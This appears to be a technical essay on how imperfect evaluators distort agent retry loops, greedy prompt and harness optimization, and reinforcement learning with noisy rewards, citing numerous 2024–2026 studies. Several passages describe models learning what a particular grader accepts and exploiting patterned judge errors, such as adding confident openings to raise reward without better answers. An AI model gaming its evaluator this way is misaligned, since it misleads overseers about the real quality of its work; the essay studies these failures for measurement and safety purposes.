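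Real task sets mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the 30% average comes from two equal groups, one in which the actor succeeds 60% of the time and one in which it never does. The first attempt still gives 27% good and 7% bad acceptances, so 79% of accepted outputs are good. But by the fifth attempt, about 95% of the tasks still in the loop are impossible for the actor, and only 20% of the outputs accepted on that attempt are good. Over all five attempts, the share of accepted outputs that are good falls to 66%, and the impossible tasks account for 86% of the false acceptances. Applying the 79% measured on first attempts to later acceptances is therefore too optimistic.

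Problems often vary this much in difficulty. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark with an average success rate of 27% per attempt. If all 128 problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never succeeds on 44 of them.

### What happened when researchers resampled against imperfect tests

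The best-known study of this effect, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), used models that are now old. The researchers had them write many solutions to each of the short Python problems in HumanEval, with the benchmark's original unit tests as the evaluator. They then used HumanEval+, a much larger hidden set of tests, to check whether the passing solutions were correct. On a task that asked for the positive numbers in a list, one wrong solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

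Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For several weak models, even the passing solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. More retries cannot close this gap, because they raise the chance that some solution passes without making a passing solution more likely to be correct, and they make it less likely to be correct when problems vary in difficulty.

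Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for errors. A correct accepted solution scored 1, a wrong accepted solution lost a fixed number of points, and returning no solution scored 0. They did not count the compute used. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

Their simplified version of the process shows why the limit comes so early. It uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B: the model solves 58% of tasks (the easy ones) with probability 0.87 and the rest with probability 0.13, and the tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. One rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. On the first attempt, a correct acceptance is five times as likely as a false one (56% to 11%). If a third attempt is needed, a false acceptance is more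 likely than a correct one (21% to 15%). Among other models, the share of acceptances that were false rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Iyengar's 2026 analysis confirms the ceiling with more benchmarks and evaluators. It also reports that the original HumanEval tests passed 31% of the *wrong* solutions from GPT-4o but only 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a weak model. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their central finding is that the share of *passing* solutions that are wrong is higher for weak models. Both results can be true because the stronger model produces far fewer wrong solutions. For example, if GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems and Vicuna 10% (invented figures), and the tests passed every correct solution, then about 5% of GPT-4o's passing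 solutions would be wrong, compared with about 12% of Vicuna's.

*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (Rykhtik, 2026) tested a single retry with two small models, Ornith 1.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 72 programming tasks. When a model's first answer failed the public checks, the model produced a fresh one. The number of tasks solved, according to hidden final tests, rose from 37 to 43 for Ornith and from 40 to 45 for Gemma. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

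The checks limited how much retrying could help, because they wrongly passed 17 of Ornith's first answers and 9 of Gemma's, and the loop never retries an answer that passes. Even if every retry had succeeded, Ornith could have solved only 55 of the 72 tasks and Gemma 63. The checks for 16 of the 40 Python tasks were very weak, confirming only that the code loaded and contained a function that could be called.

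If false acceptances accumulate on hard tasks, answers accepted on a retry should be wrong more often than answers accepted the first time. This was true for Ornith, where 8 of 15 accepted retries were wrong (53%), compared with 17 of 54 accepted first answers (31%). It was not true for Gemma, where the figures were 2 of 13 (15%) and 9 of 49 (18%). The retries include all second attempts, even those in which the model repaired its rejected answer. With so few retries, these results are weak evidence either way.

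### When more attempts help

Retrying does work in some cases. Iyengar reports results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems whose public tests rarely accept a wrong program. The share of problems solved rose from 2.9% with up to four small-model attempts per problem to 15.3% with up to 256. Stroebl and colleagues agree that the actor can keep trying when the evaluator is a proof checker that never accepts a false proof.

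The formulas give the conditions. Another attempt is worthwhile, ignoring computing costs, if

gt × (value of a good output) > (1 − g)f × (cost of a bad one)

where g is the actor's ability on the tasks *still in the loop*. In the running example, if every task is equally hard, retries pay as long as a bad acceptance costs less than 3.9 times what a good output is worth. With the half-impossible mixture, the fifth attempt pays only if it costs less than a quarter as much. A low f helps more than a high t, because further attempts can make up for false rejections and can't undo a false acceptance.

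That makes a stricter evaluator attractive in a loop with several attempts. Suppose one passes only 60% of good outputs but 1% of bad ones. With a single attempt, it delivers a good output on 18% of tasks, compared with 27% for the lenient evaluator. After five attempts, it delivers a good output on 62% of tasks and a bad one on 2.4%, compared with 69% and 18% for the lenient evaluator. Iyengar found the same trade-off with software agents that fix reported bugs. When an agent had one attempt, filtering its patches through an LLM judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. Iyengar's proposed method for setting the pass mark resulted in no judge for one attempt, a lenient mark for two and a stricter one for four or more.

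An owner also has to know f for the kind of output the loop produces. Wang and colleagues found that all three types of evaluator they tested got sharply worse at judging agent runs as the runs grew longer. A false acceptance rate measured on short answers may therefore be much too low for an agent that takes fifty steps.

### Revising in response to feedback

Most agent loops give the actor the evaluator's objections and ask for a revision instead of just sampling again, an approach that Self-Refine and Reflexion popularised in 2023. Correct feedback can help a great deal because it identifies what to fix. Feedback also makes each attempt depend on earlier ones, so the formulas for independent attempts no longer apply exactly.

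A false rejection wastes a good output when the loop generates a new output on each try. It does more harm when the loop revises, because the evaluator also gives a reason for the rejection and the actor changes good work to satisfy it. Long rubrics make false rejections common, because one wrongly failed criterion is enough to reject an output, just as one flaky test can block a correct patch.

A judge with jitter can also give contradictory feedback. It may reject a summary as too long, then reject the shortened version for lacking detail. The actor restores the text and may get the first objection again, until the attempts run out or a draft happens to pass. Wahi describes a milder contradiction between two rule files. The model that drafted prompt edits was allowed to add up to three examples at a time, but a mechanical check rejected any draft with more than one, so a draft could follow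 the model's instructions and still fail.

To test whether feedback beats a fresh start, Rykhtik also had each model repair its rejected answer using the error message. Ornith solved 38 tasks that way, five fewer than with a fresh answer, and Gemma solved 46, one more. Neither difference was significant. Because each model saw both its failed answer and the error message, the experiment can't separate their effects.

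### False lessons in memory

Some agents write down what they learned from a failure and read it before later tasks. Jitter may cause a single false rejection, but if the agent responds by storing a note such as "do not quote more than one sentence", that note will affect every task on which the agent reads it.

The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because false rejections make up a larger share of all rejections. When 30% of outputs are good, the evaluator in the running example rejects 3 good outputs and 63 bad ones in every 100, so fewer than 5% of the lessons come from false rejections. When 90% are good, the same evaluator rejects 9 good outputs and 9 bad ones, so half the lessons are wrong.

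Wahi saw a labeling error corrupt an agent's standing instructions, which serve as a kind of memory. A data-loading bug had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the evaluator counted this as an error, and the loop deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The evaluator's error was bias, but jitter could do the same damage in any loop that stores a lesson after a single rejection. Wahi's system limits this risk by starting its diagnosing, drafting and grading models afresh in each iteration and keeping lasting changes in a prompt and a log that people can read.

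### Learning what the grader will accept

Within one iteration, though, Wahi's drafting model keeps the objections to its earlier drafts for up to three attempts. This makes revision efficient, but it also teaches the model what this particular grader accepts. Wahi points out that an edit accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better tailored to the grader. Wahi suspects this from the design and has not measured it, but the grader did approve bad edits. Over about fifty iterations, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the grader and then made the agent worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

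Capping the number of attempts limits this kind of learning but doesn't measure it. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that bounds the chance of a false acceptance however the actor adapts. The rule needs a log of past runs in which someone has checked every output. The method uses this log to convert the evaluator's recent scores into a number that averages at most 1 when the output is bad, so the number for a bad output reaches 50 at most 2% of the time. If a loop has five attempts and accepts only at 50 or above, the chance of a false acceptance is at most 5 × 2%, or 10%, even if the attempts are not independent.

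The guarantee applies only while new runs resemble the logged ones, so changing the actor or the evaluator requires a new log. The method also needs many logged bad outputs, because the number can be at most one more than the count of bad outputs logged at the same attempt. Reaching 50 therefore takes at least 49 bad outputs for each of the five attempts. Hegazy and colleagues add a way to relax the thresholds when past runs justify it.

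## Keeping the change that scores best

Some loops use scores to improve the agent itself, rather than to retry a task with the same agent. They edit its prompt, its tools or the code that runs it. In each round, the best-scoring edited version replaces the current version if it scores higher on the selection set. Researchers call this acceptance rule "greedy".

In Hu and Tang's experiments, the incumbent began as a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the proposer received the current instruction, a description of the task and four inputs the model had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored all four on the same 16, 64 or 256 items and ran for 20 rounds.

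The candidate with the highest score is usually both good and lucky. The score doesn't separate the two, so the loop records the luck as progress.

### How a loop measures a gain

Suppose a selection set has 16 items, and each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A candidate solves three items that the incumbent fails, and fails one that the incumbent solves. The two versions score the same on the other 12. The measured gain is (3 − 1)/16, or 12.5 percentage points. In a paired comparison like this, only the items on which the versions differ affect the gain.

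If two versions differ on a fraction q of items and the true gain is Δ, the measured gain on a fresh set of n items has a variance of

(q − Δ²)/n

In the example, the versions differ on a quarter of the items, so the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 12 points, as large as the gain. For two equally good versions that differ on 10% of items, the standard error is 7.9 points with 16 items and 2.0 points with 256.

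An edit that improves nothing therefore has a good chance of being kept. If it is exactly as good as the current version and their results differ on 10% of items, it scores strictly higher on a 17-case suite about one time in three. Wahi's loop also keeps ties, which raises the chance of keeping the edit to about two in three.

### The winner's curse, step by step

When the loop chooses among K candidates, Hu and Tang write the measured gain of each one as

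measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error comes from the incumbent. If the incumbent happened to do badly on these items, every candidate looks better than it is. Each candidate also has its own error, which comes from its luck on the same items.

The shared error adds the same amount to every candidate, so it can't change their ranking. The ranking depends on the true gains and the own errors. Let s be the standard deviation of the true gains within the batch, and u the standard deviation of the own errors. The measured gains then have a standard deviation σ around the batch average, with

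σ² = s² + u²

If the gains follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of K candidates is on average σκ above the batch average. Here κ is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

Only part of that lead is real. The real part is the share of the variance that comes from true differences:

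h² = s²/σ²

So of the winner's lead, h²σκ is real, and the rest is luck:

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ

The shared error would add its average to the overstatement, but that average is zero on a fresh selection set. Animal breeders have long used the same reasoning to predict how much of selected parents' advantage will show up in their offspring.

If four candidates are equally good, s and h² are both 0, and the winner's whole lead is luck. If any two of them differ on 10% of items, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.10/n. Each candidate contributes half of that, so u² is 0.05/n. With 16 items, u is 5.6 points, and the best candidate appears 1.03 × 5.6, or about 5.8 points, better than the average one. With 256 items, it appears 1.4 points better. The overstatement shrinks with the square root of n, so 16 times as many items only cut it to a quarter. Comparing more candidates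 increases the overstatement. With 16 equal candidates, the winner on 16 items appears 9.9 points better than average.

Now suppose the candidates do differ, with s at 5 points. On 16 items, σ is 7.5 points and h² is 0.44, so the winner leads the average candidate by 7.7 points, of which 3.4 are real and 4.3 are luck. Choosing the top scorer was worthwhile, although its score exaggerates its lead. But if the average candidate is 9 points worse than the incumbent, the winner is still likely to be worse than the incumbent too.

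Accepting a candidate only when it scores higher than the incumbent adds a further bias when most candidates are bad. If a single candidate is truly 6 points worse than the incumbent and the difference is measured with a standard error of 6 points, the candidate still scores higher 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop records an average gain of about 3 points for a change that actually loses 6.

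Most candidates do seem to be bad. In some of their runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on 600 held-out items. Rewriting the one-sentence starting instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites beat their incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average later rewrite lost 0.2 to 13.5 points. When Hu and Tang picked winners on 16 items, the winner's real lead over the rest of the batch was 1 to 51% of its measured lead. Across all set sizes, the formula's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

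### What a judge's jitter adds

So far each answer has had one fixed score. If a judge with jitter variance J scores each answer once, the jitter adds J to every candidate's per-item variance. Jitter in the incumbent's score adds to the shared error.

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of scorings. Two equally good candidates whose correct verdicts differ on 10% of items will then receive different verdicts on 17.6% of all items, and each candidate's variance per item rises from 0.05 to 0.088. With 16 items, the highest-scoring of four equally good candidates appears 7.6 points better, up from 5.8 with an error-free judge. With 256 items, it appears 1.9 points better, up from 1.4.

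Random wrong verdicts also make real differences look smaller. With this judge, a true gain of 5 points shows up as 4.5 on average. The loop then makes worse choices but reports more progress. In the earlier example with s at 5 points, the winner's apparent lead grows from 7.7 to 8.9 points while its real lead falls from 3.4 to 2.7.

The 5% is only an illustration. A judge's verdicts vary most on borderline answers, so the effect would be larger on a task that produces many borderline answers.

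### How far loops overstate their progress

Hu and Tang also ran a study with pre-registered hypotheses. It covered four combinations of model and task, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They ran each combination eight times at each size of selection set and measured true accuracy on a fresh set of 600 held-out items. The proposer's examples of failures came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the evaluation.

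| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The loops' final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. There, the loops with 16 items raised their own scores by 12.5 points on average, while true accuracy fell by 0.6.

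The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but made no detectable difference on GSM8K. It did not stop the loops from keeping harmful changes. With 16 items, 19 of the 69 changes they kept lowered held-out accuracy, compared with 49 of 150 with 256 items. Most of those 49 drops were small, with only 17 of 1.8 points or more, which is about the standard error of the held-out measurement.

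These runs were also a harder test of the formula, which strictly applies only to changes accepted in the first round, before the loop has used the selection set for any other decision. For the 72 such changes, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items (the formula predicted 9.0), 3.2 with 64 (3.8) and 0.1 with 256 (1.3). Although the averages at 16 items agree closely, some individual predictions were far off in both directions, such as 1.9 points against a predicted 5.9 for the small model on TREC, and 12.9 against 7.0 on Banking77. The formula therefore estimates the typical overstatement well but is unreliable for any particular loop.

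A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, while most people who run such a loop already have a decent prompt. Hu and Tang therefore restarted the loop from a competent instruction with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. With 16 items it reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items it reported 6.0 and 3.6 points, and 4.6 and 2.0 of those were real. (These are averages over eight runs per setting. Hu and Tang added four of the eight after seeing the results of the first four, so they treat the pooled significance tests as exploratory.)

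### The same inflation in two prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2 are widely known programs for improving prompts automatically. GEPA prompts a model to reflect on failures, adds promising new instructions to a pool, and returns the one that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B doing the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B writing the instructions, and checked the results on 600 held-out items. The GEPA runs had a budget of 1,000 scorings. Each row below averages five runs.

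| Optimizer and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's validation scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, twice the real gain of 19.2. But the instructions it returned were about as good as those it found with 256 items. Scoring a candidate on 16 items uses less of the budget, so GEPA could run about ten times as many rounds of reflection, and the extra search seems to have made up for the worse measurements. MIPROv2 considered the same list of instructions with either set, so the smaller set gave it no extra search, and the larger set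 doubled its real gain on TREC. A small selection set makes the reported gain unreliable, but it makes the final prompt worse only in some systems.

More search also increases the overstatement. When GEPA continued to 2,250 scorings with 16 items, its pool on TREC reached 91 programs and the overstatement grew to 26.5 points. The formula predicts 14.1 points, but it assumes unselected candidates, and GEPA's pool had already passed through selection on the same 16 items.

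This doesn't contradict the gains in the GEPA paper, which reports accuracy on separate test sets. But someone who runs GEPA and reads only the validation score is relying on a number that may be inflated, because the same score was used to pick the winner.

### When there is nothing to gain

ZayxShawn tested what the greedy rule does when no real improvement is available. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models that solved 40 GSM8K test problems at temperature 0.7, so their scores varied between runs. ZayxShawn also checked each change on 120 other problems at temperature 0, and counted it as false if accuracy on those problems stayed the same or fell.

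The greedy rule made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of them were false. The weakest agent, with 0.5 billion parameters, made the most changes and lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The 1.5-billion model lost 3.1 points on average, but its results varied so much between runs that the loss could easily be chance. The largest agent lost nothing, although all its changes were false. On two other benchmarks, one of them multiple-choice science questions, the greedy rule made 12 to 16 changes per run, and 67 to 93% were false. ZayxShawn proposes replacing the greedy rule with statistical tests, which kept fewer than one change per run.

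The number of pointless changes is well supported, but the loss of accuracy rests on three runs with one very weak model, and Hu and Tang could not reliably reproduce such losses. Their early runs on Banking77 lost 5.4 points with 16 items, but in the pre-registered study the loss was 0.6 points and only four of the eight runs ended below their starting accuracy. The changes labelled "false" also include edits that did nothing, and may include some that helped, because a check on 120 problems can miss a real gain of a point or two.

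In theory, a loop can drift downwards. Suppose it tests four candidates per round on 16 fresh items, every candidate is truly 3 points worse than its incumbent, and any two versions differ on 10% of items. The best-scoring candidate then beats the incumbent in about two rounds out of three. The loop records a gain each time, but the true score falls by an average of 2 points per round. With 256 items, a candidate beats the incumbent in fewer than one round in five.

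### Lock-in

Hu and Tang's loops changed far less often than ZayxShawn's. With 16 items, they kept about two changes in 20 rounds. The experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that Hu and Tang scored each instruction once on each item and stored the result. If the current instruction had scored well by luck, it kept that score for the rest of the run.

The error in a measured gain is the candidate's error minus the incumbent's. If an incumbent's score is 10 points above its true accuracy, a new candidate scored without error has to be more than 10 points more accurate to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It would make a greedy loop reject real improvements because an earlier winner was lucky.

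Part of the mechanism is visible in their runs with 16 items, where the gap between the incumbent's score and its held-out accuracy grew over time. After subtracting the starting instruction's own gap, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. In those later rounds, a new candidate had to make up about two items out of 16. When a change replaced an already selected incumbent, its score was also less inflated than the formula for fresh items implies (5.2 points against 9.7), as one would expect if it had to beat a higher score.

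It is much less clear whether lock-in makes the loop miss real improvements. In a set of runs with 256 selection items, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on held-out items fell only to 16%, but nearly all of those apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The share with larger held-out gains fell to 2.3%, about the same as the share that won on the selection set.

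Candidates may also share some of the incumbent's luck, because a rewrite usually keeps much of the old wording. If that wording happens to suit the 16 items, the rewrite benefits too, and it can beat the incumbent without making up the full excess in the incumbent's score.

Hu and Tang tested the obvious fix, drawing a new selection set in every round, in one setting with three runs and 64 items. The loop made 33 changes instead of 16, a larger share of them were harmful (39% against 25%), and the final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, because the trial was small and the runs with fresh items also had fewer usable candidates per round. Still, it is consistent with the idea that an incumbent with a luckily high score blocks bad candidates as well as good ones. When most proposals are harmful, the harm this prevents may outweigh the improvements it blocks.

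A loop with a jittery judge can create a similar bar by storing the incumbent's score. If jitter made that score too high, every later candidate has to beat the inflated score. Re-scoring the incumbent in each round replaces the old jitter with new jitter, which removes that part of the bar. The part that comes from reusing the same items remains, and the loop may start to churn as ZayxShawn's did.

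### Memories and whole harnesses

Early luck can also persist without an explicit comparison between versions. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and read them before later ones. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst of three identical runs were 4.4 points apart without notes and 7.8 points apart with a note-taking method called ReasoningBank. Across two methods and 12 groups of tasks, the variation between runs rose in 17 of 24 cases. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so the individual figures mean little, but the direction is fairly consistent.

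In one example, when a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface. Occasionally an estimate was close enough to pass by luck, and the agent noted the formula as a useful strategy. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the formula afterwards.

Ye and colleagues also found that the benefit of the notes depended on task order. In the benchmark's default order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. In shuffled orders, it lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Papers on these agents usually report one run in the default order. If a researcher tries several methods once each and publishes the best, the winner's curse applies to the choice of method too.

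*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested loops that rewrite an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The study divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On the final test, the chosen harnesses averaged 63.2% over three models, the same as the original harness. One model's score rose by 1.2 points, one did not change, and one fell by 1.4.

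The harness was chosen using only 10 tasks, so each task was worth 10 points and luck probably had a large effect on which harness won. The final test was also small and could have missed a real improvement of a few points. Still, the result undercuts the common practice of searching and reporting on the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues did that, the evolved harness scored 69.7% on a single attempt, up from 67.6%. Running the original harness five times and keeping any answer that passed the tests scored 82.0%. Much of the apparent improvement in a harness may come from having more attempts.

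Their results on games were very different. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent has to work out the rules by playing, an agent that could rewrite its whole harness scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 with a fixed harness and the same budget. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the scores were 38.2 and 21.1. Each figure is the best score reached during a run, so luck inflates all of them somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The true differences between versions are large here compared with the noise, so h² in the formula is close to 1. The agent was also adapting to one game at a time, so its changes didn't have to work on new tasks.

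### The missing experiment on jitter

We can learn little directly from these experiments about the jitter of an LLM judge. Hu and Tang used deterministic scoring and ZayxShawn used exact matching, neither of which has this jitter, and Wang and colleagues used unit tests to choose harnesses. Ye and colleagues gave their agents the true result of each task because they had found an LLM judge's verdicts too noisy, which at least suggests the problem is real.

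*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with true quality, which many teams would accept. When the judge had to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Both jitter and bias contribute to this shortfall, and re-scoring would fix only the jitter.

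*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) used an LLM judge to select solutions in an evolutionary search and found that the judge's scores varied more for poor solutions than for good ones. If that holds generally, jitter would do the most harm early in a run, when the candidates are weakest. However, the paper measured only the variation in scores, not how often jitter changed which solution survived.

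A team could test this directly with fairly little compute by saving the answers of an incumbent and its candidates, having the same judge score them ten times, and applying the acceptance rule to each set of scores. The answers would be identical, so any change in the winner would come from the judge. Measuring the effect on a whole run would take more compute because each choice of winner leads to different proposals in the next round. The team would have to run many complete loops, half with one scoring per answer and half with an average of several.

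## Training a model on noisy rewards

A greedy loop uses a score to choose between finished versions of an agent, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score to adjust the model's weights. One training run therefore uses thousands of noisy scores. Random errors can largely cancel out over that many scores, but systematic errors can build up. Papers from 2025 and 2026 disagree sharply about how much noise training can tolerate.

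### How a score changes the weights

Many current reasoning models learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In each training step, the model writes several outputs for the same task, often 8 or 16, and the evaluator scores them. The training software then computes an advantage for each output:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the output's reward, m is the mean reward of its group, and s is the group's standard deviation. Training adjusts the weights to make tokens more likely in outputs with a positive advantage and less likely in outputs with a negative one. An advantage of 2 contributes twice as much to the adjustment as an advantage of 1. Most versions also use clipping, which limits how far one step can change a token's probability.

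Subtracting the mean adjusts for task difficulty, since 0.7 may be an excellent score on one task and a poor one on another. Dividing by s puts all groups on the same scale, however spread out their scores are, which causes problems when the judge is jittery.

### When jitter looks like a difference in quality

Suppose four outputs are equally good and a judge scores them 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.71. The mean is 0.705 and the standard deviation is 0.011, so the advantages are about −0.45, 1.34, −1.34 and 0.45. Scores of 0.70, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.80 would give the same advantages. Training therefore treats jitter of a hundredth or two as a large difference in quality.

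Jitter favours different outputs each time, so its effects on the model mostly cancel over many training steps, but it still wastes computation and can hide real differences in quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how often an advantage has the right sign, which depends on the ratio of the true spread in quality to the jitter. If the two are equal and the jitter is normally distributed, an output one standard deviation better than its group gets a positive advantage about 84% of the time. If the jitter is twice as large as the true spread, this falls to about 69%. The sign is probably wrong more often late in training, when the model's outputs have become more alike but the judge is as jittery as before.

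Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the four advantages shrink to between −0.015 and 0.015, and a group whose scores are spread ten times as widely counts ten times as much. DAPO, another variant, discards groups in which every output has the same reward, but it would keep the four scores above because they aren't exactly tied.

Pass/fail errors can also break a real tie. If all eight outputs in a group are correct and the evaluator has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each one, at least one fails in 57% of groups. When exactly one fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38. DAPO keeps this group even though there is nothing to learn from it.

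*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) scales reward differences by a fixed constant, called the temperature, instead of by the spread of rewards in the group. For pass/fail rewards with a little added noise, it proves that noise of up to a tenth of the temperature changes an output's weight by at most 22%. If the noise is as large as the temperature, the bound allows a factor of seven and is of little use.

Rare extreme errors harm training differently, because a single extreme score inflates the standard deviation and shrinks the advantages of all the other outputs. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise with frequent extreme values to the rewards and tested a method built to resist outliers. On one set of competition problems, a small Qwen model scored 32.5% with this method and 22.5% with standard GRPO. A judge limited to scores from 0 to 1 can't make errors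 that extreme.

### The condition on pass/fail errors

Let q be the chance that the model's output is good, f the evaluator's false acceptance rate and g its false rejection rate. (In the retry formulas, g was the chance that an output is good.) A good output earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − g, and a bad one with probability f. The expected reward is therefore

q(1 − g) + (1 − q)f = f + (1 − f − g)q

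With f at 10% and g at 20%, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7q. If the model improves from 30% good outputs to 40%, its expected reward rises by 7 points instead of 10, so the signal is weaker but still has the right sign. The constant f cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

If f + g equals 1, the evaluator passes good and bad outputs equally often, so the reward provides no training signal. If the sum is above 1, bad outputs pass more often than good ones and training makes the model worse.

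*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap between the advantages of good and bad outputs is J/s, where J is 1 − f − g, known in statistics as Youden's J, and s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Dividing by s doesn't restore the lost signal. With the same error rates, noise reduces the gap from 2 to 1.4 when half the outputs are good. When only a tenth are good, it reduces the gap from 3.3 to 1.9, a larger proportional loss.

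False acceptances and false rejections can also do different amounts of damage at the same J. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports results from Rad and colleagues' programming experiments. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. One possible reason is that false acceptances shrink the gap J/s more when few outputs are good. If 20% of outputs are good, a false acceptance rate (f) of 60% and a false rejection rate (g) of 10% give a gap of 0.63, while swapping the two rates gives 0.82.

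Many training runs include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving far from the original model. Random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so training can settle at a lower accuracy however long it runs. Without the penalty, a weaker signal in the right direction would, in theory, only delay learning.

### Why errors that depend on content are different

The formula assumes that every bad output has the same chance f of passing and that every good output has the same chance g of failing. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption and point out that real evaluators can violate it, for example when certain phrases make the evaluator more likely to accept a bad output.

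Suppose a judge passes every good output and 5% of ordinary bad ones, but 80% of bad outputs that open with a confident summary. At first, only 1% of bad outputs open this way, so f, the share of bad outputs that pass, is 5.75%. If 30% of outputs are good, the expected reward is 0.34. The model can raise this to 0.86 by always adding the opening, without giving any more right answers. f + g stays below 1 throughout, so meeting that condition doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation.

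*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on decimal sums. Random errors at a rate of 20% mostly delayed learning. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the models could learn to trigger false acceptances, they stopped improving or lost the ability altogether, sometimes from a very low initial error rate.

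The distinction between random and patterned errors is different from the one between jitter and bias. An evaluator may give a particular text the same wrong verdict every time, but the error acts as random noise in training if nothing recognisable in the text predicts it and the model seldom writes the same text twice. The judge in the example might change its verdict from one scoring to the next, and training on its scores could still lead the model to add confident openings.

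### Flipping rewards at random

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate noisy rewards comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Lv, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group average. They reversed the rewards for every output on a random share of the questions.

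With clean rewards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, f + g is exactly 1, and training failed, as the formula predicts.

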